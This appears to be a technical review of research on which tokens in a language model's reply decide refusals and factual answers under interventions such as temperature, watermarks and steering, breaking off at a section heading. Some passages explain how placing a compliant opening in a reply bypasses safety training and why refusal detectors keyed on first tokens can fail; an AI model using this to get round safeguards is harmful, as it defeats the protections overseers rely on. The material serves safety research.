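# Which tokens matter most when an intervention disturbs a language model's refusals and factual answers

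## Tokens, entropy and interventions

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. It predicts each token from the text so far, including the tokens it has already produced. Developers alter this process for many reasons, such as marking the text as machine-made, making replies more varied, changing the model's tone or training it for new work. Any change to how a model produces its tokens is an intervention, and interventions have side effects. The model may now get a question wrong that it used to answer correctly, or comply with a dangerous request that it used to refuse.

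This harm may be greater at some tokens in a reply than at others. Changing a digit in the dose makes a medical answer false, while changing an adjective may leave it true. Researchers therefore ask at which tokens an intervention does the most damage, measured as the drop it causes in the rate of good outcomes. They also ask whether a quantity measured while the model is writing could identify those tokens in advance. The usual candidate is entropy, which measures how uncertain the model's prediction of the next token is.

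### From a prefix to the next token

At each step the model takes in a prefix, which consists of the user's prompt and whatever the model has already written. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives the example prefix "So long and thanks for", after which the model assigns "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. A random draw picks "all", and the model adds it to the prefix and calculates the probabilities for the next token. Answering a question works the same way. Asked who wrote *The Origin of Species*, a model may put most of its probability on "Charles", and once "Charles" is in the prefix, "Darwin" becomes the most probable token.

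The full list of candidates is much longer than four. Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025), in *Large language models and the entropy of English*, found that tokens average four to five characters of English text, and that one open model, OLMo 2, has a vocabulary of 100,278 of them. The network's raw output is a score for every token in the vocabulary. These scores are the logits. A function called softmax turns them into the next-token distribution, a set of probabilities that add up to 1:

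pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the logit of token i and T is the temperature, which the operator sets. A temperature above 1 shrinks the gaps between logits and flattens the distribution, while one below 1 sharpens it. Suppose there are only two possible tokens, with probabilities 0.99 and 0.01 at T = 1. At T = 2 their probabilities are about 0.91 and 0.09, so the unlikely token is about nine times as likely as before.

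The operator also chooses how to pick a token from the distribution. Sampling draws one at random according to the probabilities. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. *Large Language Models*, a set of University of Washington lecture slides, describes this as a local maximum because each step takes the best next token without searching for the best whole sentence. Temperature has no effect on greedy decoding, since dividing every logit by the same positive number leaves their order unchanged.

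### Entropy and its units

The entropy of a next-token distribution is

H = −Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ

Entropy calculated with natural logarithms is measured in nats. The 0.99 and 0.01 distribution has an entropy of 0.99 × 0.010 + 0.01 × 4.605, or about 0.056 nats. An even split between two tokens gives 0.693 nats. If all 100,278 tokens in OLMo 2's vocabulary were equally likely, the entropy would be about 11.5 nats.

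Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* that entropy belongs to a position rather than a word. The same token can appear where the model is nearly certain in one sentence and where it has several plausible options in the next. Entropy also doesn't depend on whether the favoured token is correct. A model that puts 0.99 probability on the wrong year can have the same entropy as one that puts 0.99 on the right year.

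At most positions, a language model is nearly certain of the next token. Wang and colleagues collected more than a million tokens of mathematical reasoning from Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, at temperature 1. Just over half had an entropy below 0.01 nats, and only a fifth exceeded 0.672. If the model were choosing between two tokens, 0.01 nats would correspond to odds of roughly 760 to 1, and 0.672 to a split of about 60 to 40. Models also become more certain with more context. When Scheibner and colleagues fed models ordinary English text, a cluster of positions near zero entropy emerged as the preceding text got longer.

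Entropy figures such as 0.672 can't be compared across papers without knowing their units. Scheibner and colleagues measure entropy in bits, using base-2 logarithms, as does *Representational Curvature Modulates Behavioral Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (2026). One bit is 0.693 nats. Wang and colleagues write only "log", without giving the base. Their 0.672 equals 0.97 bits if it is in nats, or 0.47 nats if it is in bits.

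Entropy also differs between models, even closely related ones. In *Who Wrote this Code?*, Lee, Hong and colleagues (2023) built a watermark, a hidden statistical mark that identifies machine-written text. They applied it only where entropy exceeded a threshold. For the programming model StarCoder, they searched thresholds from 0.3 to 1.2. For StarCoder-Instruct, a version trained to follow instructions, they had to search from 0.01 to 0.2 because its entropies are lower. A threshold that allows watermarking at many positions in StarCoder's output could rule out nearly all positions in StarCoder-Instruct's.

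Entropy also depends on temperature. With the same logits, the entropy of the two-token example above rises from 0.056 nats at T = 1 to 0.31 at T = 2. Wang and colleagues include temperature in their entropy formula, but Lee and colleagues do not, although they sampled from StarCoder at a temperature of 0.2. Some studies also simplify the calculation. *TreeAdv* (2026) sums over only the 20 most probable tokens and treats the rest as having zero probability, which can only lower the result. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026), a study of models that refuse too much, uses only the entropy of the first generated token and averages it over 250 prompts per dataset, so a low average is weak evidence about any single prompt.

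Entropy describes one distribution. To compare the distributions before and after an intervention, researchers often use the Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence:

D(P‖Q) = Σᵢ pᵢ log(pᵢ / qᵢ)

It is zero when P and Q are identical and grows as Q gives less probability to tokens that are likely under P. Its value depends on the order of the two distributions. In the example, going from the distribution at T = 1 to the one at T = 2 gives 0.063 nats, and the reverse gives 0.124 nats.

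### What interventions change, and how to measure the result

Raising the temperature flattens the next-token distribution at every position. A watermark uses a secret rule to favour some tokens. In the common KGW design, the rule pseudorandomly splits the vocabulary at each position into "green" and "red" tokens and adds a fixed bonus to the green logits. The split ignores meaning, so words that a refusal needs, such as "report" or "dangerous", can land on the red list, as *Watermarking Degrades Alignment in Language Models* (2025) points out. Activation steering adds a vector to the network's internal activations while it runs, rather than to the logits. Fine-tuning changes the model's weights by training it further on new examples. Instruction tuning is the kind of fine-tuning that turns a text predictor into an assistant, and Jurafsky and Martin describe it as further training on instructions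 paired with suitable responses.

A safety-trained model should refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones. It can fail by answering a harmful request or by refusing a harmless one, which is called over-refusal. Both failures need to be measured, because a model that refuses everything makes no errors on harmful prompts. In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) measured both, using 2,500 harmful prompts and 2,885 harmless ones. They counted a final reply as a refusal if at least three of four classifier models labelled it as one.

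An intervention's damage to factual accuracy is how much it lowers the share of correct answers. *Invisible Ink, Visible Lies* (Ye, Hu and colleagues, 2026) measures this damage for watermarks by comparing replies to the same prompt with and without a watermark. It counts the answers that changed from right to wrong and subtracts those that changed from wrong to right. The prompts included a passage containing the answer, so the study measures faithfulness to the supplied evidence. Other studies ask questions without such a passage and measure recall, which can fail for different reasons.

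### The claim and its rivals

The claim under test is that an intervention does most of its damage at a few low-entropy positions. When a model is nearly certain of the next token, often only one token is right, so an intervention that promotes another can do a lot of harm. If the model is instead split between two synonyms, swapping one for the other does no harm. Lee and colleagues applied this reasoning in their watermark, which leaves low-entropy tokens alone because a single wrong token can break a program.

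For refusals, the claim rests on how uniform their openings are. *Safety Instincts* (2025) reports that entropy starts and stays low in safe refusals but is higher and more variable in unsafe replies. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) shows ten greedily decoded refusals, each with "sorry" as its third token and "cannot", or the start of "can't" or "don't", as its seventh. The paper adds that this pattern does not identify where the refusal is causally decided. For facts, *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) cites work that places a model's commitment to an answer at the first token it generates. It also cites evidence that supplying the first few tokens of a compliant reply is enough to bypass safety training.

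The claim that a few positions dominate the outcome is separate from the claim that low entropy is a good way to find them. A position has high stakes when the chance of a good outcome depends heavily on which token the model picks there, but the definition of entropy doesn't guarantee that the model is certain at such positions. *On the Tip of the Tongue* cites a finding that the first token of a made-up passage carries the strongest signal of uncertainty, which would put a decisive position at high entropy. High entropy doesn't guarantee high stakes either, since *TreeAdv* found that some high-entropy positions are mostly whitespace and brackets, where the choice of token seldom changes the meaning.

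On a rival view, the decisive minority of tokens are the most uncertain ones. Wang and colleagues call these "forks", words such as "however", "suppose" and "since" that affect which direction an argument takes. They trained models on mathematics by reinforcement learning, using only the 20 per cent of tokens with the highest entropy for the updates. Qwen3-32B trained this way scored 63.5 per cent on the AIME 2024 competition problems, against 55.8 per cent when every token contributed. Training the smaller Qwen3-8B on only the other 80 per cent made its performance much worse. These experiments concern learning to solve mathematics problems, and they don't show whether refusals or remembered dates have similar forks.

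A second rival explanation is that the outcome is settled before the model writes anything, and the visible tokens mostly carry it out. Ri and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the internal state of four reasoning models at the first token of their "thinking", the text such models write before replying. The classifier predicted the eventual refusal or compliance with an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.95, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking. The token itself was a much worse predictor, and the signal in the internal state rose sharply at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, found something similar for decisions to call a software tool. Steering the model along the direction that encoded the decision reversed its behaviour in 7 to 79 per cent of cases, depending on the model and test. *Where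 Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025), however, gives evidence that the written reasoning causally influences refusals. On prompts where different lines of reasoning led to different outcomes, its experiments regenerate the text from successively longer prefixes to find the sentences responsible.

The remaining view is that harm accumulates over the whole prefix, so no small set of positions dominates. An old argument for this view treats every token as an equal and independent risk. If each token had a 1 per cent chance of error, only 37 per cent of 100-token replies would be free of error. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025) reject this argument in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, arguing that perhaps 5 to 10 per cent of tokens, those that depend on distant context, account for most of the risk. They concede that nobody has measured all the quantities in their model on a single benchmark.

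An intervention's effects can accumulate even without errors. *Train Where the Quantized Model Goes* (2026), which studies models whose weights are stored at lower precision to save memory, notes that even a plausible substitute token changes the prefix for every later prediction, an effect called prefix drift. Ye and colleagues isolated this effect by watermarking the ordinary words of an answer and switching the watermark off at the factual token. The model's attention to the evidence still fell as the watermark in the preceding text became easier to detect. *Thinking Leakage* (2026) separates the effect of steered text from that of activation steering itself by passing the text back through the model with the steering turned off. The text alone still shifted the internal activations in the steered direction, though by less than the steering and text together.

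These views predict different results when an intervention spares some positions. If the low-entropy claim is right, sparing the few positions where the model is most certain should preserve most refusals and most facts. If forks matter most, sparing those positions should help little, and sparing the uncertain ones should help more. If the model decides before the first token, an intervention that changes only sampling should seldom reverse the decision, but one that alters the model's internal state while it processes the prompt could. If harm accumulates, protecting the token that contains the fact should work well early in a reply and less well later, as more altered text precedes it.

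## Calculating the damage done at one token

An intervention can change the next-token distribution at every position in a reply, but most experiments record only the final result, such as a fall in correct answers from 80 to 74 per cent. A formula from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which systems learn from rewards, divides such a fall exactly among the positions. It also separates how far an intervention moves the distribution at a position from how much the choice of token there matters, two things that the low-entropy claim tends to conflate.

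### An exact sum over positions

Let p be the original model's next-token distribution and q the altered model's. For any prefix s, let V(s) be the chance of a good outcome if the original model writes the rest of the reply. Appending token a changes this chance to V(sa). For a finished reply, V is 1 if the outcome is good and 0 otherwise.

The altered model then writes a reply, and we calculate V after each token. V starts at the original model's success rate, and its final value, averaged over many replies, is the altered model's success rate. The damage is the average fall in V from start to end, which equals the sum of the average falls at each token.

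If the original model chose the next token, V would stay the same on average, since V(s) is the average of V(sa) weighted by p. The altered model weights the same values by q. The average fall at prefix s is therefore Σₐ [p(a|s) − q(a|s)] V(sa), and adding up the positions gives

damage = Σₜ E_q { Σₐ [p(a|sₜ) − q(a|sₜ)] V(sₜa) }

Here sₜ is the prefix before position t, and E_q is an average over the prefixes that the altered model writes.

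Reinforcement-learning researchers call this the performance difference lemma. *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (2026) credits it to Howard (1960) and Kakade and Langford (2002), and states it for processes with a fixed number of steps. That version fits text generation if we treat each prefix as a state and each token as an action. *Semiparametric Off-Policy Inference for Optimal Policy Values under Possible Non-Uniqueness* (2025) uses the same step-by-step cancellation to prove a version for processes that never end.

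The formula is exact and applies to any intervention that produces a next-token distribution at each prefix, whether it acts on logits, activations or weights. If a gate restores the original distribution at a position, p equals q there and the position contributes nothing. If an altered early token makes a later mistake more likely even when the original model generates the rest, V falls at the early token and the formula counts the harm there.

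A two-token answer illustrates the sum. Suppose the answer is right only if both tokens are right, and an intervention lowers the chance of getting each one right from 0.9 to 0.8. The chance of a right answer falls from 0.81 to 0.64, so the damage is 0.17. The first token contributes 0.09, because the intervention lowers the chance of getting it right by 0.1, and the original model would then have got the second token right with probability 0.9. The second token contributes 0.08, because its chance also falls by 0.1, but this affects the result only in the 80 per cent of replies that began correctly.

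The lemma also holds when the original model writes the prefixes and the altered model continues them. The contributions are then 0.08 and 0.09. The total is the same but is divided differently between the positions, so the share of the damage attributed to one token depends on which version of the lemma the researcher used.

### The shift and the stakes

Each position's contribution has a simple upper limit:

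contribution at s ≤ TV(p, q) × [maxₐ V(sa) − minₐ V(sa)]

TV is the total variation distance, the amount of probability that the intervention moves from some tokens to others. The term in brackets is the stakes, the difference between the highest and lowest chances of success that can result from the choice of token at this position. If either factor is zero, the intervention does no damage at that position. If a study reports KL divergence, we can calculate an upper limit on TV, because TV never exceeds √(KL/2). In the earlier example of a token with probability 0.99 at temperature 2, the KL divergence is 0.063 nats, so TV can be at most 0.18, and its actual value is 0.08.

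Suppose an intervention adds 2 to the logit of every token except the original model's most likely one. This multiplies the other tokens' combined weight by e², or about 7.4. If the most likely token had probability 0.99, it drops to 0.93. If it had probability 0.5, it drops to 0.12, losing more than six times as much probability. Suppose also that replacing the 0.99 token always ruins the outcome (stakes of 1), while replacing the 0.5 token lowers the chance of success by only 0.1. Multiplying the lost probability by the stakes gives damage of 0.059 at the low-entropy position and 0.038 at the high-entropy one.

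The result depends on how strong the intervention is.

| Bonus to every rival | Probability lost by the 0.99 token | Probability lost by the 0.5 token | Stakes at the 0.5 token for equal damage, if stakes at the 0.99 token are 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.006 | 0.122 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0.017 | 0.231 | 0.07 |
| 2 | 0.059 | 0.381 | 0.16 |
| 4 | 0.345 | 0.482 | 0.72 |
| 6 | 0.793 | 0.498 | none (stakes cannot exceed 1) |

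A weak intervention barely changes a confident prediction, so low-entropy positions account for most of the damage only if errors there matter many times more than errors elsewhere. At a bonus of about 4.6, the confident and uncertain tokens both lose 0.49 in probability. Above that, the confident token loses more because it started with a higher probability. The claim that low-entropy positions matter most can therefore be right for a strong intervention and wrong for a weak one on the same model and prompts.

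Under greedy decoding, the bonus has no effect until it closes the gap between the top two logits, and then the chosen token changes. If one token has probability 0.99 and a single rival has the rest, the bonus must exceed 4.6 to change the output. If the two tokens are equally likely, any bonus is enough. Greedy decoding therefore protects confident positions from moderate changes to the logits.

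### Low entropy can hide a long tail

A fixed bonus has the same effect whether the favoured token has one rival or a thousand, because it multiplies the rivals' combined weight. The effect of temperature depends on the number of rivals. At T = 2, each token's weight becomes the square root of its old probability, which raises the relative weight of unlikely tokens most. A token with probability 0.99 keeps about 91 per cent of the probability against a single rival, 50 per cent if a hundred equally likely rivals share the remaining 1 per cent, and 9 per cent if ten thousand do. The entropies before the change are 0.056, 0.102 and 0.148 nats, all far below the 0.672-nat threshold for the most uncertain fifth of tokens in the Qwen3-8B data. Truncation rules, which discard unlikely tokens before sampling, remove much of this effect.

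Two positions can have the same entropy and still differ in how much probability the top token loses when the temperature rises. A position where the top token has probability 0.979 and one rival has an entropy of 0.102 nats, the same as the position where the top token has probability 0.99 and a hundred rivals. At T = 2, the 0.979 token still has a probability of 87 per cent. A study that calculates entropy from the 20 most probable tokens, rescaled to add up to 1, would record only 0.020 nats for the hundred-rival case and rank the more fragile position as the more certain.

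Feng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Entropy*, also argue that very different distributions can have the same entropy. They want a measure for training that ignores noise among unlikely tokens, so they use the second-order Rényi entropy, −log Σp². For predicting damage from temperature, this measure ranks the positions in the wrong order, giving 0.042 for the one with one rival and 0.020 for the one with a hundred. The sum of the square roots of the probabilities is a better guide at T = 2, because the favoured token's new probability is the square root of its original probability, divided by that sum.

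### Four combinations of entropy and stakes

Most text has little of either. Wang and colleagues found that word endings and code fragments are among the lowest-entropy tokens. Many of these tokens only finish something the model has already begun.

High-entropy tokens whose choice matters little are also common. *Reasoning Pattern Matters* (2025) gives the example of a model whose probability is split between "company" and "company's", where either word leads to the same conclusion. *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* (2025) examined the 1 per cent of tokens with the highest entropy and found mostly line breaks and mathematical terms such as "sqrt" and "times". Words such as "But", "Wait" and "Perhaps" appeared instead among the 1 per cent with the lowest probability. This fits poorly with the view that high-entropy tokens are the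 connecting words that redirect an argument.

A position can also have both high entropy and high stakes. *Reasoning Pattern Matters* tests models on whether two figures in company reports refer to the same fact. In one reply, the choice between "2024" and "2023" determines the period of a figure, and a later choice between "different" and "consistent" determines the answer.

The low-entropy claim depends on the remaining combination, in which the model is nearly certain of the next token and a different token would change the outcome. For example, when a model copies a digit from one line of a calculation to the next, the context leaves little doubt about the digit, and a wrong one can make the result wrong. The opening words of a refusal may be another example.

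### Measuring stakes by resampling

Researchers measure by experiment how much the choice of token affects the outcome, because the next-token distribution doesn't show this. They cut a reply off at some position, put a chosen token there, let the model finish the reply many times and count the outcomes. This estimates V(sa) directly.

In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) measured how individual tokens changed GPT-3.5's final answers on seven tasks. At each position in a reply, they tried every alternative token with a probability of at least 5 per cent and generated 30 continuations for each. Analysing a single reply took about a million tokens. In one case, the model had to identify an American actress by her date of birth. Until token 34, the most common final answer in the continuations was the correct one, Robin Tunney. The original reply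 then named Mia Sara, who was born in a different year, and after that almost every continuation ended with the wrong answer.

A statistical test found at least one abrupt change in 27 to 43 per cent of replies to mathematics and knowledge questions. The rate was 63 per cent for a puzzle about joining the last letters of names, 7 per cent for stories and zero for a coin-flipping puzzle. In most replies without an abrupt change, the model favoured one outcome throughout. The study also gives some support to the view that harm accumulates. Across the seven tasks, the average chance of sampling a whole reply without drawing a token that greatly changed the likely outcome was 13 to 33 per cent. In most replies, the risk of drawing such a token built up slowly over many tokens, though a few contributed heavily.

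If the true chance of an answer is 50 per cent, an estimate from 30 continuations has a standard error of about 9 percentage points, enough to create apparent jumps. *Forking Fast* (Bigelow, Zur and colleagues, 2026) therefore used 200 continuations on 100 multiple-choice questions, and 1,000 on two of them. As the number of continuations grew, the fluctuations shrank at almost exactly the rate expected of sampling noise. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the outcome curves became smooth except at a few forking points, where the likely answer changed sharply, sometimes after a single token. Near these points, testing every sixteenth token instead of every fourth raised the error from 0.067 to 0.159, so a coarse search can miss them. This is good evidence that a few positions have most of the influence on the answer, though it comes from short multiple-choice replies by two models with 8 billion parameters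 each.

### Why an outcome can settle in a narrow window

In *Blink of an eye*, Li, Karan and Chen (2025) offer a theory of these sudden changes that treats a model's possible replies as a mixture of groups, such as right and wrong answers or safe and harmful ones. If the model regenerates only a short stretch at the end of a reply, the new reply will almost always belong to the same group as the original. If it regenerates a long enough stretch, the remaining prefix no longer identifies the group, and the new reply could come from any of them. A critical window is the span of positions between these two cases.

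The theorem concerns a group of replies A inside a larger group B. For example, A could contain replies that reach one particular answer, and B all replies that use the same method. Suppose that at some cut, prefixes from A and B are almost the same, with a total variation distance of at most ε, while prefixes from B rarely match any from outside it, with a distance of at least 1 − ε². Rewriting a reply from A then produces almost the same distribution of replies as B. The distance between the two distributions is at most ε(1 + max(1, W)/√2), where W is the total probability of replies outside B divided by that of replies inside it. This bound doesn't grow with the length of the reply, and it is 0.085 when ε = 0.05 and the two probabilities are equal.

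The theorem doesn't guarantee that such a cut exists. Li and colleagues show that narrow windows occur in several simplified models of text, including one that treats a mathematical solution as a random walk towards a right or wrong answer. The larger the difference between a good and a bad solver at each step, the shorter the window, whatever the length of the solution. They also describe refusals this way, by assuming that safe replies always open with some form of refusal and harmful ones don't. The window falls on the opening tokens because of this assumption.

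They also tested the theory more directly in experiments. They had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fill in five blanks, choosing between two options for each, such as "Pirate" or "Ninja". Across 10,000 regenerated replies, the chance of getting the same set of answers jumped exactly where the model wrote the tokens that distinguished the options. They then tested three models on seven reasoning benchmarks, using 400 questions from each. They cut each reply at successive points and generated 100 new continuations from each point. They counted a critical window when the chance of reaching the same answer rose by more than 0.5 between one cut and the next. On the MATH benchmark, these windows occurred in 42.2 per cent of replies from Llama-3.1-8B, 30.2 per cent from Phi-3-7B and 16.6 per cent from Qwen-2.5-7B.

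Replies with a window were less accurate. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, the gap was 42 to 55 percentage points, depending on the model. Hard questions could produce both hesitation and mistakes, so a window may not cause the error. The cuts also fell at fractions of the reply's length, so a window may cover many tokens.

### Why a smooth curve can hide high stakes

Jumps in an outcome curve don't measure stakes directly. When the model writes token a at prefix s, the chance of a good outcome changes by

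V(sa) − V(s) = [1 − p(a|s)] × [V(sa) − V(other tokens)]

where the last term is the average chance after the other tokens, weighted by their probabilities. Take a position with stakes of 1, where the right token has probability 0.99. V rises from 0.99 to 1 when the model writes it, a change too small to notice. With a probability of 0.5, the same stakes would produce a jump of 0.5. A single token can therefore pass the threshold that Li and colleagues used only if the model gave it a probability below one half.

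Forcing alternative tokens avoids this problem, but only for the tokens that researchers try. Both forking studies ignore alternatives with a probability below 5 per cent, so they have nothing to test where the favoured token's probability is above 0.95. Their lists of forks will therefore omit any decisive position where the model is nearly certain of the token. *Reasoning Pattern Matters* also misses decisive low-entropy positions, because it shortlists high-entropy positions first and tests replacements only there, to reject the harmless ones.

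He, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Where Hindsight Credit Can Reside* that the information a token gives about the outcome, averaged over the model's own choices, can't exceed the entropy at that position. They use this limit to argue that reinforcement learning has little to gain from low-entropy tokens. They describe entropy as a ceiling on a token's credit, since a high-entropy position may still have no bearing on the outcome.

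This ceiling applies to the model's ordinary sampling and does not limit the damage an intervention can do. At the position with stakes of 1 and a token of probability 0.99, an observer who sees the token knows the outcome, but gains only 0.056 nats of information because the outcome was already easy to guess. Adding 2 to the rival's logit raises the entropy to 0.25 nats, and the ceiling rises with it.

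### What forking tokens show

*Mitigating Overthinking in Large Reasoning Language Models via Reasoning Path Deviation Monitoring* (2026) found entropy as concentrated as in the Qwen3-8B data, with the 60 per cent of tokens lowest in entropy adding almost nothing to the total. Wang and colleagues also ran an experiment that comes closer to measuring stakes, which neither result does. They sampled the forks, the most uncertain fifth of tokens, at one temperature and all other tokens at another, then scored the model on AIME problems from 2024 and 2025.

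Lowering the temperature at the forks hurt accuracy more than lowering it elsewhere, which supports the view that the model benefits from exploring different paths there. Raising the temperature, which flattens the distributions, did more harm at the other, low-entropy positions than at the forks, and could reduce the output to nonsense. But there were four times as many low-entropy positions as forks, so the experiment doesn't show that each was more vulnerable than a fork.

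A model can change its approach at many points in a long solution, but a refusal or a one-line factual answer may contain no such point. The entropy figures still show that low entropy is too common to identify decisive positions on its own. A gate that protected every token with entropy below 0.01 would protect about half of the reasoning text, including many word endings.

### Comparing entropy with measured effects

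Several studies from 2026 compare entropy with the effect of a change, but they measure different parts of the damage formula. *What Broke & Why* (2026) measured the shift in a model after reinforcement learning on mathematics. It found a rank correlation of 0.95 between a token's entropy and the change in its log probability, and the most uncertain 10 per cent of tokens accounted for 70.3 per cent of the total change. Part of this pattern is arithmetic, since the bonus of 2 in the earlier example lowers the log probability of a token with probability 0.5 by 1.43 and that of a token with probability 0.99 by only 0.06. Training that pushed equally hard on every token could therefore produce a similar correlation.

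Forced replacement removes this difficulty because it changes the token completely at both kinds of position. *EP-GRPO* (2026) randomly replaced either the 5 per cent of tokens with the highest entropy or the 5 per cent with the lowest in a model's mathematical reasoning. Replacing the high-entropy tokens reduced accuracy more than 3.5 times as much. This is the clearest evidence here against the low-entropy claim, at least for mathematics. The paper suggests that the model can often repair a damaged low-entropy token from its context. However, the lowest 5 per cent are an extreme group that may consist largely of easily repaired tokens, and the group's average could hide a few decisive ones.

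Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Cornerstones or Stumbling Blocks?*, trained a small Qwen3 model to imitate a larger one and selected 200 candidate tokens on which the two persistently disagreed. They then banned one token at a time from the small model's output and measured the change in accuracy. Only 3.5 per cent of the bans caused a statistically significant drop of at least one percentage point on MATH-500 problems, and 1.5 per cent did so on IFEval, a test of following instructions. Entropy had almost no correlation with the effect (less than 0.07 in either direction). These results support the idea that the damage is concentrated in a few tokens, but count against using entropy to find them. However, a ban removes a token from every position, including those where it makes no difference, and most effects were near zero, which left little variation for entropy to predict.

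A different test measured which parts of a finished chain of reasoning a model needs to answer. *Demystifying Entropy-based Selection for Chain-of-Thought Compression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) deleted parts of six models' reasoning and had them answer from what was left. Choosing sentences by entropy, high or low, generally worked no better than choosing them at random. Among individual tokens, keeping the low-entropy ones helped only in mathematics, and digits explained the advantage. When the researchers also restored the internal activations from the full text, keeping only numbers recovered almost all of the original performance on AIME 2025 with 10 to 20 per cent of the tokens. Without the digits, the remaining low-entropy tokens did worse than a random selection on MATH-500. A token's content mattered more than how certain the model had been when writing it. However, the experiment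 only tested how models use reasoning that is already written, and a token that a model can do without afterwards may still have determined what it wrote next.

Entropy is somewhat informative when a model chooses between courses of action. *Native Active Perception as Reasoning for Omni-Modal Understanding* (2026) studied an agent that decides how to examine audio and video. Of the turns identified as forks, 79.2 per cent had entropy above the average for their run. A gate set at that average would have missed the other 20.8 per cent, which mostly came from short runs or easy questions where the agent followed a single path. Refusals of plainly harmful requests and answers to familiar factual questions may resemble those easy cases, with little uncertainty at the token that determines the result.

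## How the opening of a reply settles a refusal

Refusals are the best-known case in which a few tokens seem to decide an outcome. A safety-trained chat model usually answers a plainly harmful request with a stock refusal phrase, and after that phrase it seldom goes on to help. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) called this pattern shallow safety alignment in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. Safety alignment is the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests, and it is shallow if it changes the model's predictions mainly at the first few tokens of the reply.

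### Stock openings

Qi and colleagues gave two chat models the 330 harmful instructions in HEx-PHI, a safety benchmark. Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1 per cent of its replies with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and Gemma-7B-1.1-IT began 96.7 per cent with "I am unable". To test whether such phrases affect what follows, the researchers used the base versions of both models, which have had no safety training. They started each reply with a refusal opening, let the base model write the rest, and had GPT-4 judge whether the result was harmful.

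| Opening placed at the start of the reply | Harmful replies, Llama-2-7B base | Harmful replies, Gemma-7B base |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

This directly measures V, the chance of a good outcome from a given prefix. For Llama, the longest opening raises V from 0.31 to 0.98, and "I apologize" alone accounts for more than four-fifths of the rise in both models. The base models have learned from ordinary text that someone who apologises and declines doesn't usually go on to give instructions. The test counts only harmful replies as failures, so an incoherent reply would pass as safe. Conversely, a safety-trained model becomes much more likely to produce harmful content if its reply begins compliantly.

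Qi and colleagues then compared each safety-trained model with its base version. They paired the 330 instructions with harmful answers and calculated the KL divergence between the two models' next-token distributions at every token of those answers. The divergence was much higher at the first few tokens than later on, so safety training changed the predictions most at the start of the reply. The experiment with forced openings showed that the start also has a large effect on whether the model refuses. Partway through a harmful answer, a safety-trained model predicts much the same next words as a model with no safety training.

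Newer models still begin refusals with stock openings. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) collected repeated replies to questions from WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. In Llama-3.1-8B, the token "I" opened the large majority of refusals and almost no compliant answers. Compliant answers most often began with "The" (31.2 per cent) or "To" (28.2 per cent). In Qwen3-8B, the same was true of "I" and "As" (from "As a language model") together.

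Refusals begin predictably enough that developers use a reply's first token to detect them. *Do Stop Me Now* (2025) describes a metric that estimates the chance of a refusal by adding up the probabilities of listed refusal openings at the first position, without generating the reply. *SDialog* (2025), a toolkit for building and testing conversational systems, also treats "I" as a sign of refusal. These detectors depend on how a model usually begins its replies, and they would fail on a model that began its helpful answers with "I'd be glad to".

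### Why training concentrates on the first tokens

Qi and colleagues attribute the pattern to the replies a model is trained on. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates replies written by people, who don't naturally begin by helping with a crime and then refuse. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the model is rewarded for replies it generates itself. Once it reliably opens with a refusal, almost none of those replies begin harmfully, so training rarely penalises what the model would write after a harmful start.

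Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, add an explanation based on the size of the training updates. Fine-tuning raises the logit of each token in an example reply, with a gradient of size 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that token. The gradient is 0.9 for a token with probability 0.1 and 0.01 for one with probability 0.99. After a harmful request, a base model gives low probability to the opening tokens of a refusal, but higher probability to the rest once the opening is in the prefix. The first tokens therefore get the largest updates.

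The formal version assumes what Lyu and colleagues call autoregressive consistency. For any small number ε, there is some position after which the base model gives every next token in the example a probability above 1 − ε. After that position, the matrix that records how each next-token probability changes with each logit has squared entries summing to less than 2ε. If a unit change in the weights changes the logits by at most C, it therefore changes the next-token probabilities by at most C√(2ε). Lyu and colleagues extend this result from one training step to many, and conclude that predictions late in the reply stay close to the base model's. The proof covers supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected replies.

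Lyu and colleagues checked the assumption with 256 harmful instructions, each paired with a refusal and a harmful answer. In Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, the probability of the next token rose sharply after the first few positions in both kinds of reply, then levelled off at around 0.5, far below the near-certainty that the theorem assumes. They call this a soft version of the assumption, since many wordings of the same refusal share the probability.

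At 0.5, though, the bound adds no information, because the sum of A's squared entries can't exceed 0.25 for any distribution. A limit of 2ε is informative only when ε is below 0.125, which requires tokens with a probability above 87.5 per cent. The theorem also restricts the learning rate and the number of steps, and therefore how far the weights can move in total, so it explains the direction of the effect better than its size.

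A later token with probability 0.5 still gets half the maximum update, and a refusal contains many more later tokens than opening ones. But most of those later updates can only teach the model how to phrase a refusal that has already begun. They don't teach it to stop a harmful answer, because the training examples contain no harmful answers. The lack of examples that start harmfully and then stop is therefore the stronger explanation for what happens after a harmful start, and the shrinking updates help explain why training on whole refusals doesn't make up for it.

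### How certain models are when they refuse

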